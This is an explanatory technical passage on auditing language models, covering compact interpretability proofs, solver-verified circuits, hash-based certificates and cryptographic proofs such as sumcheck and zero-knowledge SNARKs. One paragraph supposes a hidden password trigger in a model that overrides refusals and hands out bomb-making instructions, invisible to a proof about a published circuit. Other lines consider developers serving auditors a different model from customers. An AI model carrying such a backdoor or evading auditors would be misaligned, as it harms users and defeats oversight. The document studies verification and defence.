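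The proof also gives a stronger result than sampling. If the explanation's prediction E(x) is "the largest number", an accuracy of at least 95% means the explanation is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. Testing 6,623 random inputs would estimate that error without any insight into the model, but by the same count of operations it would take more than a thousand times the compute of the 2²⁵ proof. An unlucky sample could also make the estimate wrong, a risk the proof doesn't carry. Because C counts the inputs on which it can show that the model is right, the auditor also gets a worst-case claim about that part of the domain.

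### Assuming the worst about the rest

The explanation is that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Copying a number raises its score by about 22 more, on average, than it raises the score of any other candidate. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but only about one sequence in 8,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

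The remaining parts of the model have very little effect. A direct path around the attention head adds an amount to each candidate's score that depends on the last number in the sequence, but these amounts average only about 2.5 in size. The order of the numbers hardly matters either.

Researchers usually test a claim like this with an ordinary ablation. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention that depends on position, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. This result is good evidence that the part is unimportant, but it doesn't prove anything about the unaltered model, in which the part isn't zero.

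Their proofs instead use a worst-case ablation, which they call "pessimal". C sets the unexplained part to the possible value that would do the most damage. If the model still gives the right answer, it must also do so with the part's actual value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attention head gives the maximum a lead of 20 points over every other candidate, and that the direct path can reduce this lead by at most 5 points, whichever number comes last. Then the maximum wins in every case, and C has replaced up to 64 checks with one. Now suppose that one last number could reduce the lead by 25 points. Because the shorter proof relies on a single check, C then can't certify any of the cases, even if the model gets every other one right.

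### From every sequence to pairs of numbers

The first big reduction in verification work is possible because the attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from the four numbers. An average can't be worse than the worst value in it, so if the model errs on a sequence that contains several different smaller numbers, it also errs on some simpler sequence in which one of them replaces the others.

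C therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, such combinations, compared with 16.8 million full sequences. C assumes the most damaging order for each one. It also computes the model's components as five tables at the start and reuses them, so each case takes a few operations. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

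The sub-cubic proofs never check three numbers together, and they use much more of the explanation. Since the attention head mostly ignores small numbers, C can group all numbers well below the maximum and assume that the head copies the most damaging of them. If another number in the sequence is too close to the maximum for this, C counts the sequence as an error without further checks.

Assuming the worst about two parts of a model separately can be far too pessimistic, because the two worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose the model's score is f + g, and both parts depend on the same whole number y. When y is even, f is 10 and g is between −1 and 1. When y is odd, f is 0 and g is between 9 and 11. The score is therefore always at least 9. But the smallest value of f is 0 and the smallest value of g is −1, so a calculation that treats them separately can only guarantee a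 score of at least −1.

We can fix this by moving the average of g for each y into f before taking the minimum. The first part is then always 10 and the second is at least −1, so the guarantee is 9. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick". Without it, the guaranteed accuracy of the sub-cubic proof falls from 70% to 35%.

A further version replaces the table of attention scores with its strongest pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number. This pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next one, so C needs little computation to put a limit on everything else in the table.

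| Proof | FLOP | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, dominant attention pattern only | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |

The figures are averages over the 151 models, and the powers of two are rounded. At this size, using only the dominant pattern saves no compute, because splitting the table into patterns also takes compute.

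The savings grow as the inputs get longer. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOP, or 2⁷⁰ times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4%.

### Why a shorter proof guarantees less

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, is an attempt to measure how much of a model an explanation leaves out. It counts the values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the structure the proof assumes is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs only the five tables, which have about 12,800 entries.

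Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs generally leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which suggests they contain more understanding, but they also give weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues compare this to compression. A short description of a model omits details, and a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is omitted.

Among proofs of the same kind and length, better explanations give better guarantees. Across the 151 models, proofs that rely on the dominant attention pattern tend to guarantee a higher accuracy when that pattern accounts for more of the attention table. The correlation is moderate (R² of 0.41 in the clearest case). A later study, *Interactions between crosscoder features*, reports that subsequent work extended the method to models that do modular addition and other group operations, where a more detailed explanation also improved the guarantee.

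This makes the method attractive for grading explanations. A developer who claims to understand a model could report how short a proof that understanding allows and how much the proof guarantees. But someone has to specify correct behaviour first, which is easy for "output the largest number", while nobody has a comparable formula for when Claude should refuse a request.

### The proof still has to read the model

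Compact proofs are short compared with the list of possible inputs, but not compared with the model. The sub-cubic proof takes about two million operations for a model with 8,320 weights, or around 250 per weight.

Let v be the number of possible tokens and d the width of the model. The model's two largest weight matrices, which convert tokens to activations and back, have v × d entries each. The sub-cubic proof takes on the order of v²d operations, plus a term for the length of the input. Doubling v would therefore double the size of those matrices but quadruple the v²d term.

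Gross and colleagues got the computation needed to check the attention scores and the direct path down to the order of v × d, which is about what it takes to read those matrices once. They couldn't do the same for the copying step because, although they knew what it did, they didn't understand how the weights did it well enough to avoid multiplying out the matrices. Even if they had, C would still have had to read the weights, as any direct check must.

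### How small errors become large ones

A proof about a deeper model faces another problem, which is that errors from simplifying its parts may have to be assumed to combine in the worst possible way. This problem arises even in the one-layer transformer, where the table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues took the dominant pattern of the finished product, the remaining error was small. They had to make the worst-case assumption when they simplified each matrix before multiplying, and the resulting limit on the error was so many orders of magnitude larger than the actual error that it guaranteed nothing.

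The general form of the problem is a simple inequality. Let e_l be the largest possible error after layer l, s_l the new error that the explanation introduces at that layer, and K_l the layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Then

e_l ≤ K_l · e_(l−1) + s_l.

If each layer adds an error of 0.01 and does not amplify earlier errors (K = 1), the total error after 30 layers is at most 0.3. If each layer can double earlier errors (K = 2), the upper bound is more than ten million. An explanation can therefore be accurate to within 1% at every layer without giving a useful bound on the error in the output.

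Real language models have much larger constants. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proved a version of this inequality with a proof assistant and applied it to TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks. The constants for five blocks were between about 160,000 and 600,000. If every later block had a constant of 160,000, an error of 0.002 in the first block could in principle exceed 10¹⁰⁰ by the end. The largest error Andric observed anywhere in the model was about 2.

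In another of Andric's experiments, weakening one component of block 15 changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final activations by up to 42. The disturbance therefore grew about tenfold over the six remaining blocks, whereas constants of 160,000 would allow it to grow by a factor of more than 10³¹.

So errors mostly don't compound, but a proof has to include a reason why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, human-readable reason exists. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens. An auditor might reasonably accept such an argument for an honest developer's model, but it would be less reassuring if the developer had a reason to choose atypical weights.

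### Can a program write the proof?

People wrote all of these proofs by hand, for particular tasks and architectures. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a crosscoder could, in principle, remove much of this work. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. Once there is a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, it can apply to any model that has a trained crosscoder.

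The recipe follows the inequality for growing errors. For each input, the verifier receives a list of feature activations and checks that they reconstruct the model's initial activations closely enough. It doesn't need to rerun the encoder that produced the list, because any list that passes this check will do. It then bounds, layer by layer, how far the crosscoder's reconstruction can drift from the model's real activations.

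Part of the new error at each layer comes from interactions between features. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2 to the same ReLU, so that it outputs 1. Alone, the first would give 3 and the second 0, so adding their separate effects overstates the output by 2. A proof that treats features one at a time has to allow for all such differences.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports an attempt to reduce these interactions through training. Most of its experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied on average 30% of the total size of all the features' contributions there. A penalty on the other contributions raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. A stronger penalty raised it to 92% but increased reconstruction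 error by 25%.

The study then deleted all but the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer. With a standard crosscoder, this preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features could recover, compared with 63% when a moderate penalty was added. GPT-4o judged the features about as easy to interpret with the penalty as without it. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction looked similar in a family of models whose sizes span three orders of magnitude.

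This is progress on one source of error, but it hasn't produced a useful proof about a whole model. The bounds are meaningful within a single MLP layer (the part of a transformer block that isn't attention) but vacuous for the full network. The study covers attention only partially and hasn't yet dealt in detail with layer normalization, which rescales activations between steps. Reconstruction also got worse with depth. Even with all features in place, the standard measure of recovered performance fell from over 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

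### Proving things about a circuit alone

It is easier to prove something about a circuit than about the entire model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) translates circuits into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that either finds a counterexample to a claim or proves that none exists. One test task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it.

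Somani checks four properties of each circuit. The circuit must choose the same mark as a short symbolic program on every listed prompt. Its choice must not change when irrelevant parts of the prompt change. Each edge must be necessary, meaning that deleting it changes the choice on at least one prompt. Finally, the choice must stay the same under every small disturbance of the circuit's final activations.

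The last property covers infinitely many cases, so testing individual cases cannot establish it. But it is easy to check when the final step is linear. Suppose the chosen mark's score exceeds the other's by m, the weight vectors u₁ and u₂ produce the two scores, and each final activation changes by at most ε. The worst disturbance reduces the lead by ε times the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of u₁ and u₂. The choice is safe exactly when m is larger than this.

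For a model with about 8,000 parameters, circuits with three and six edges passed all four checks on 128 inputs per task. At the scale of GPT-2 Small, Somani first looked for circuits in the trained model. A circuit for matching brackets was right on every prompt used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A second attempt got 255 of 256 right. The third was right on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it is a poor summary of the model.

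Somani then changed the model to make the proof easier. He used fine-tuning to remove the normalization steps, which are awkward to express in a solver's formulas, and replaced two attention heads with simple programs. After some calibration, a quotation circuit with three edges passed all four checks on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds. An earlier encoding had taken about eight minutes to build the formula for a single prompt. The altered model predicts text only slightly worse than the version without the programs (perplexity 25.6 versus 24.7; lower is better).

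The guarantee is precise, but it covers only those 1,280 prompts and the choice between two marks, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list. It also applies only to the rebuilt model, so it is no evidence that the original worked this way. A developer could still use the approach by deploying the rebuilt model, which would mean designing a model that can be verified instead of trying to verify an existing one.

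"Three edges" also makes the circuit sound smaller than it is. One of its nodes is an entire MLP layer, which has about 4.7 million weights in a model with GPT-2 Small's dimensions. The solver's formulas have to account for those weights, even though the diagram fits on one line.

### Certificates that record a measurement

Andric's more modest approach, BlockCert, works on larger models. It replaces each block of a transformer with a "surrogate" written in a simple, explicit format, and issues a certificate for each surrogate. The certificate lists the largest and average errors, the share of tokens on which the surrogate closely matches the original, and the share of the model's loss that the replacement leaves essentially unchanged. It also contains hashes of the files. A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

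The verifier loads the files, compares their hashes with the certificate, and recomputes the figures. Andric did this for GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B. A block passes if the surrogate reproduces at least 94% of the token outputs to within 0.01 and at least 90% of the loss is unaffected. Replaying all of TinyLlama on ten test prompts took about 16 seconds on a laptop.

These figures describe only the prompts tested. Andric used two prompts for GPT-2 Small and four or ten for the other models, and the set of ten totals 251 tokens. By the formula for random samples, ten prompts give very little information about the average error on other prompts, and Andric chose these by hand. The figures barely changed when Andric moved from the four prompts to the ten for five of TinyLlama's blocks, which is mildly encouraging.

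A more basic limitation is that the surrogates in these experiments are copies. Each has the same architecture and weights as the block it replaces, so the small errors come only from numerical differences between two programs that do the same calculation. Such a certificate confirms that someone copied the block correctly but doesn't explain the block, and checking it takes no less computation than running the model. The format could also hold a much simpler surrogate, and measuring how much the error rose would then be informative.

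The hashes prevent a developer from swapping the files unnoticed after the certificate appears, but they don't show that the recorded activations came from the model customers use. To establish that, the verifier would need some independent link between the files and the deployed model.

### The circuit and the model around it

| Method | What the check establishes | Domain | Cost of the check | Who needs the weights |
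|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues, compact proofs | Accuracy is at least b | All 16.8 million sequences | 2²⁵ FLOP (cubic), 2²¹ (sub-cubic) | Whoever runs C needs all of them |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | A limit on the crosscoder's error, so far empty for a full model | Every input in a dataset | No figure for a full model | Whoever computes the limits needs all of them |
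| Somani, solver | Four properties of a three-edge circuit | 1,280 listed prompts | 67 seconds | The verifier needs the circuit's weights |
| Andric, certificates | The recorded errors and hashes are correct | 2 to 10 prompts | 16 seconds for TinyLlama | The verifier needs the surrogates, which contain the model's weights |

Only the solver gets by with part of a model's weights, and it can do so because its claims are about the circuit. Whether the circuit stands for the whole model is a separate claim. To conclude that a model behaves in a certain way on a domain, an auditor needs both:

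1. The circuit behaves that way on every input in the domain.
2. The model gives the same answer as the circuit on every input in the domain.

The compute needed to check the first claim depends only on the circuit and the domain. If the circuit stays the same size while the model around it grows a thousandfold, the check takes the same amount of compute, though solvers can still take exponentially long in the worst case. The second claim is about the model as well, so a direct check has to run the model on the inputs or bound everything outside the circuit. Somani ran both the rebuilt model and its circuit on all 1,280 prompts to establish that they agree.

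Suppose Anthropic published the weights of a small refusal circuit from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The auditor could prove that, within this circuit, strong activity in the harmful-request features always leads to a refusal. Now suppose the full model also contained a hidden mechanism that overrides refusals whenever a prompt includes a certain password. The published circuit would be the same, so the auditor's proof would still be valid even though the model would give bomb-making instructions to anyone who used the password.

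Parts of a model outside a circuit can matter even when nobody has planted anything there. Before replacing the two attention heads that seemed to handle quotation marks, Somani removed both from the model. The model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because it had another way of doing the task. An auditor who looked only at the selected circuit would have missed this backup.

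Compact proofs avoid the gap between circuit and model, because C takes in all the weights and uses the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. However, someone has to run C on the whole model. The developer already has the weights and could do this, but would then need to convince the auditor that C returned b, for example with a cryptographic proof.

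## How can a cryptographic proof make checking cheaper than computing?

An auditor can check a cryptographic proof with much less work than the calculation took, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it and a few random questions can expose a false answer with near certainty. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, so the simplest example to start with is a single product of two matrices.

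### Checking a product without multiplying

Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). This C is unrelated to the calculation C in a compact proof. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts, and 166 and 65 are the same number. Working modulo a prime keeps every number small and exact, and still allows division by any number except zero.

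*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) presents a check that Freivalds found in 1977. The verifier draws a random number r, forms the column x = (1, r), and tests whether Cx equals A(Bx). With r = 10, Bx is (65, 87) and A(Bx) is (239, 543), or (37, 38) modulo 101. Cx is also (37, 38), so the verifier accepts. The verifier only multiplies matrices by columns, which takes far fewer steps than multiplying two matrices.

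If the prover changes the 50 in C to 51, the second entry of Cx goes up by r while A(Bx) stays the same, so the check fails unless r is 0, which happens with probability 1/101. For matrices with n columns and a prime p, a false product passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p, so a larger prime makes the check more reliable.

For a 1,024-token prompt and a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product takes about 17 billion multiplications. Freivalds' check takes about 25 million, roughly 680 times fewer, because it uses each weight once instead of once per token. For a single token, the check therefore takes no fewer multiplications than computing the product.

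An outside auditor can't use this check directly, because it requires A, B and C. In a language model, these include the weights and the intermediate results of every layer.

### Relying on weights the verifier never reads

Before answering any questions, the prover publishes a commitment to the weights. The commitment must be binding, so that the prover can't later find different weights that match it, and hiding, so that nobody can learn the weights from it (Fiore, 2024, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Secure and Private Machine Learning*). With each output, the prover then supplies a proof that the output came from weights matching the commitment. If every customer's answer comes with such a proof, the developer can't run one model for the auditor and another for everyone else.

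A Merkle tree is a simple way to build a commitment out of hashes. The prover splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. This last hash, typically 32 bytes long, is the commitment. To reveal one block out of a million, the prover sends the block and 20 other hashes, and the verifier recomputes the path to the top of the tree.

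A verifier who sees a few individual weights learns nothing about the rest. The remedy is to encode the weights so that a single number depends on all of them. Thaler gives an example modulo 11. The lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) differ in one place. Read as coefficients, they become the polynomials 2 + x + x² and 2 + x, which have different values at 10 of the 11 possible points, so comparing them at one random point will probably reveal the difference. When the prime modulus is much larger than the list's length, two different lists give different values at almost every point.

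A polynomial commitment uses this. The verifier names a point, and the prover returns the polynomial's value there, with a proof that the value comes from the committed polynomial. Computing that value still requires reading all N weights, but the prover does this instead of the verifier.

In hash-based schemes, the prover puts the encoded weights in a Merkle tree. The verifier sends a random number, which the prover uses to fold the polynomial that represents the weights into one of half the length. The prover commits to the result and repeats the step until one number is left. A list of eight million weights takes 23 folds. The verifier then opens a few random positions to check that each fold follows from the one before. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses 153 positions.

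Other schemes combine the weights into a point on an elliptic curve. Their proofs are usually shorter, but a large quantum computer could forge them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes hash-based schemes as plausibly secure against such computers.

### Turning a matrix into a formula

To apply this to matrices, we number the rows and columns from 0. The entries of A are then A(0, 0) = 1, A(0, 1) = 2, A(1, 0) = 3 and A(1, 1) = 4. Exactly one formula without squares or higher powers of either variable gives these four values:

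A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y.

In the same way,

B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y and C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.

Mathematicians call such a formula the multilinear extension of the matrix. It extends the matrix because x and y can be any numbers. For example, A(3, 4) is 11, although A has no row 3. The formula for a larger matrix needs one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs 24 variables.

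Each entry of C is a row of A times a column of B, and the formulas obey the same rule at every point:

C(x, y) = A(x, 0) · B(0, y) + A(x, 1) · B(1, y).

### Sumcheck, step by step

The verifier draws a random row point, 3, and a random column point, 5. From the claimed product, it computes C(3, 5) = 166, which is 65 modulo 101. The prover now has to show that the sum on the right-hand side of the rule also equals 65. It does this with the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented.

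1. The prover puts a variable in place of the 0s and 1s and sends the polynomial g(x) = A(3, x) · B(x, 5) = 2x² + 24x + 70.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166, the value of C(3, 5).
3. The verifier draws another random number, 4, and computes g(4) = 198.
4. The verifier checks this against A(3, 4) · B(4, 5) = 11 × 18 = 198.

Only the last step uses A and B, and it needs just one value of each. If B contains weights, the prover opens the commitment to B at the point (4, 5), and the verifier never sees the matrix.

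With 4,096 rows and columns, the sum has 4,096 terms and the protocol takes 12 rounds. Each round removes one variable and halves the number of terms. Thaler illustrates several rounds with the polynomial h = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, whose values add up to 12 over the eight ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1.

| Round | Prover sends | Verifier adds the values at 0 and 1 | Random number | Value there |
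|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8x³ + 2x + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 2 | 69 |
| 2 | x + 34 | 34 + 35 = 69 | 3 | 37 |
| 3 | 5x + 16 | 16 + 21 = 37 | 6 | 46 |

In each round, the sum must match the last value from the previous round. At the end, the verifier computes h(2, 3, 6), which is also 46.

Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* gives timings for this protocol with a verifier who has both matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns took 2.17 seconds, and the proof took the prover another 0.03 seconds. The verifier needed 0.09 seconds, and the two sides exchanged 264 bytes. Doubling the number of rows and columns raised the multiplication time to 18.23 seconds and the verifier's time to 0.30 seconds, but added only 24 bytes. Freivalds' check takes the verifier a similar number of steps, but the prover has to send the whole product. With sumcheck, the prover doesn't need to send the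 intermediate matrices inside a model.

### How a false product gets caught

Suppose again that the prover changes the 50 in C to 51. This adds xy to the formula for C, so at (3, 5) the verifier gets 181, which reduces to 80, while the true product gives 65. The false formula agrees with the true one only if x or y is 0, which happens about 2% of the time.

The prover now has to defend the value 80. The honest polynomial adds up to 65, so the verifier would reject it immediately. A false polynomial such as 2x² + 39x + 70 does add up to 80. But at 4 it gives 258, or 56 modulo 101, while A(3, 4) · B(4, 5) is 198, or 97, so the verifier rejects it. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so any false polynomial passes with probability at most 2/101. In total, the verifier accepts a false C at most about 4% of the time.

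The prover must send its polynomial before learning the random number. If it knew the number would be 4, it could send 2x² + 94x + 93, which adds up to 80 and gives 97 at 4.

An error of 4% is far too high, but it shrinks as the set of possible random numbers grows. Thaler notes that practical systems often use a set with between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ members. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the error is then at most 48 divided by 2¹²⁸, or about 10⁻³⁷. Some systems do most of their arithmetic with a smaller prime because that is faster, and draw only the random numbers from a larger set.

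### From one product to a whole model

A model computes many such products in sequence, and the verifier works through them backwards. It knows the output, so it can evaluate the output's formula at a random point. Sumcheck reduces the check of that value to two claims, one about the last layer's weights and one about that layer's input, each at a single point. The verifier checks the claim about the weights against the commitment. The layer's input is the output of the layer before it, so the verifier can repeat the step layer by layer back to the prompt, which it also knows. The GKR protocol, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, does the same for any layered sequence of additions and multiplications.

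Errors accumulate much more slowly here than in the compact proofs, where each layer could multiply the error from the one before. Every claim in this chain is exact, and a false claim has a tiny chance of passing each step. These chances add up, so 10,000 steps with an error probability of 10⁻³⁷ each have a total error probability of at most 10⁻³³.

*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes of the values that pass between layers. The prover can then work on all the layers at once, but the verifier must check one proof per layer.

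### Functions that are not sums and products

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but a ReLU depends on whether its input is positive, and numbers modulo a prime have no sign. A lookup argument solves this with a table of all allowed input-output pairs. For 8-bit inputs, the table for a ReLU has 256 rows, from (−128, 0) to (127, 127). The prover then shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

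Solberg uses a method called LogUp for this. A random number turns each pair into a single number. Suppose the prover looked up 3, 5 and 3 in a table containing 3, 4 and 5. Then, for any Z,

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 3) + 0/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 5).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup. The right side has one for each row of the table, and its numerator is the number of times the prover used that row. If the prover had used 6, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 6), and no choice of counts could make the right side match. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z, using sumcheck to add the fractions. If the prover looks up 6 p times, the test misses it, because the fractions add up to p/(Z − 6), which is zero modulo p. Systems with a small prime therefore have to split their lookups into batches of fewer than p.

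Lookups can take up most of the prover's time. In *Certified but Private* (2026), the prover spent 45.08 seconds on a small ReLU network that recognizes digits, with 43.59 seconds going to lookups and only 0.35 to matrix products. The balance is probably different for large models, because lookup time depends on the size of the table as well as the number of lookups, and the table's size matters most when the network is small.

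### Why the model has to use whole numbers

Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which are rounded after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, a common 16-bit format rounds 2,049 to 2,048. Starting from 2,048 and adding 1 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Solberg points out that a model's results can therefore depend on which other requests the hardware is processing at the same time, and that a change in one token changes everything the model writes afterwards.

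A proof needs a single right answer, so the developer converts the model to integers with explicit rounding rules. For example, to divide 1,234 by 100 and drop the remainder, the prover supplies the quotient 12 and the remainder 34. The verifier checks that 1,234 = 12 × 100 + 34, and a lookup confirms that the remainder is between 0 and 99.

The integers also have to stay smaller than the prime. Modulo 101, a proof that an output is 65 doesn't rule out 166. Solberg uses a prime of about 2³¹, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹, so the margin is small.

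The resulting proof covers only the integer model. It doesn't cover any answers customers get from the floating-point original, and an explanation that holds for one version may not hold for the other.

### Removing the conversation

So far, the verifier has had to be present to draw random numbers. Those numbers are all it sends, and it chooses them without using any knowledge of the weights. The Fiat–Shamir transformation replaces them with hashes. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next random number. The prover can't tailor its polynomial to that number, because changing the polynomial changes the hash. The exchange becomes one file that anyone, such as a regulator, an insurer or a journalist, can check at any time by recomputing the hashes.

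The drawback is that a dishonest prover can try again in private as often as it likes. With an error of 4%, it would need about 25 attempts on average. If the interactive version has error ε and the prover computes Q hashes, its chance of success is at most about Q · ε. With an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, even 2⁶⁰ hashes give it a chance of at most about one in a trillion.

False proofs therefore exist, but finding one takes an infeasible amount of computation. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a SNARK ("succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge").

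### Keeping the weights secret

A short proof can still leak information. The numbers in the polynomial 2x² + 24x + 70 depend on the entries of A and B, and an outsider who collects enough such numbers can solve for the entries with simultaneous equations. Solberg's system doesn't prevent this, because he designed it for models whose weights are already public. Each proof reveals 153 of about four million positions in the encoding of a typical block of weights. Because the encoding is twice as long as the weights, any half of it is enough to reconstruct them. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would expose every weight of a closed model.

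A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (Chiesa, Forbes and Spooner, 2017) develops a version of sumcheck with this property. A common method is to add a random polynomial to g. The prover commits to a random m(x), say 5x² + 30x + 11, and announces that m(0) + m(1) = 57. The verifier draws a number, say 2, and they run sumcheck on g + 2m, which is 12x² + 84x + 92. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 280, which is 78 modulo 101. This matches 65 + 2 × 57, where 65 is the claimed sum for g. Since m is random, the combined polynomial tells the verifier nothing about g beyond the sum it was already checking.

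Besides masking this one message, the developer must use a commitment that hides the weights and reveals nothing further when opened at a point, as Fiore explains. The statement being proved remains public. If the developer proves that an explanation has an average error below 5%, the auditor learns that the error is below 5%, along with whatever the explanation discloses.

### Proving that proofs were checked

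Checking a proof is a calculation, so a prover can prove that it checked one. The verifier of this second proof learns that a valid first proof exists without seeing it. This technique, called recursion, helps when the first proof is long. The prover can use a fast system that produces long proofs for the model's computation, then a slower system that produces short proofs for the much smaller task of checking the first proof.

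Aggregation combines many proofs into one. A developer who tests a refusal explanation on 6,623 prompts might produce one proof for each prompt, then merge the proofs in pairs. Each new proof shows that two earlier ones are valid and adds up their errors. After 13 levels, a single proof covers the average error for the entire sample. The auditor must still check that these are the prompts it drew.

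Merging claims before proving them can take less work than proving each one separately. Suppose the prover claims that A(3, 4) = 11 and B(3, 4) = 15. The verifier draws a random number, 7, and asks only for the value of A + 7B at (3, 4), which should be 11 + 105 = 116, or 15 modulo 101. If either claim is false, at most one of the 101 possible random numbers would hide the error. Xia and colleagues describe a system that uses a related technique, folding, to combine the proofs for individual training steps into one certificate for a whole training run.

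Recursion also gives the prover more work, because it has to express every step of the verifier as additions, multiplications and lookups. The hashes that a hash-based verifier computes are awkward to express this way. Solberg cut the hashing in Sable's verifier by a factor of more than four to prepare for recursion, but has so far built only parts of the recursive layer.

### What the verifier has to know about the architecture

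Zero-knowledge proofs usually hide a model's weights but not its design. In the GKR protocol, as Fiore presents it, the verifier has to know the function it is checking. For a neural network, this means knowing the number and sizes of the layers, the operations in each layer and the connections between them. The verifier needs these details to know what to check at each step, but developers may regard them as trade secrets. The verifier's work also grows with the number of layers.

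Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) try to solve both problems in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* ("zk" stands for zero knowledge). They represent a network as a graph of matrix operations, and the prover commits to both the graph's structure and the weights. The prover then works backwards through the graph and, instead of sending the resulting messages, sends a "proof of proof" that a verifier who had seen them would have accepted them. For M operations on n × n matrices, they claim that the prover's time grows in proportion to Mn², while the proof's length and the verifier's time grow only with log(Mn). They say no earlier approach achieved these growth rates while keeping the architecture hidden.

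The code for *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* comes with measurements for a network with 1,024 layers and about 1.07 billion weights. The proof is 99 KB long and takes 0.17 seconds to check. A version with 16 layers, and so 1/64 of the weights, has a proof of about 87 KB, so proof length grows very slowly with network size. Cong and colleagues received a "Functional" badge for the code, which means reviewers could run it, but not that they reproduced the figures. The network is a plain stack of identical layers without attention, so these results don't establish how well the method would work for a language model.

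A hidden architecture can be a disadvantage for an auditor. A circuit explanation is a claim about particular components, so the auditor has to know that they exist and what they compute. A proof that a committed network produced an output establishes less when the network's design is hidden than when it is public.

### How the costs grow

The table compares how resource use grows with the size of the computation, ignoring constant factors. S is the number of additions and multiplications, and D is the number of layers. Groth16 and Plonk are widely used general-purpose proof systems. They work on an arithmetic circuit, which is a computation written out as additions and multiplications. This kind of circuit is unrelated to the circuits studied in interpretability research.

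| Method | Prover's time | Proof length | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds, one n × n product | Nothing beyond the product | n² | n² |
| Sumcheck, one n × n product | n² on top of the product | log n | n², or log n plus two openings of commitments |
| GKR, regular structure | S | D log S | D log S, plus openings |
| Groth16 | S log S | Constant | Constant |
| Plonk, with elliptic-curve commitments | S log S | Constant | Constant |
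| Hash-based systems | S log S | About log² S | About log² S |
| Cong and colleagues | Mn² | log(Mn) | log(Mn) |

In every case, the verifier must also read the statement, including the prompt and the output. The GKR row uses a refinement from *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, which reduced the prover's time from S log S to S for computations with a regular structure.

The constant-size proofs of Groth16 and Plonk depend on a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret number and then has to destroy that number. Anyone who keeps it can forge proofs, so an auditor shouldn't accept a setup that the developer ran alone. Groth16 needs a new setup for each arithmetic circuit, Plonk can reuse one, and hash-based systems don't need one. In the general-purpose systems, someone also has to process the whole circuit once to produce the short key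 that verifiers use, which takes at least on the order of S steps.

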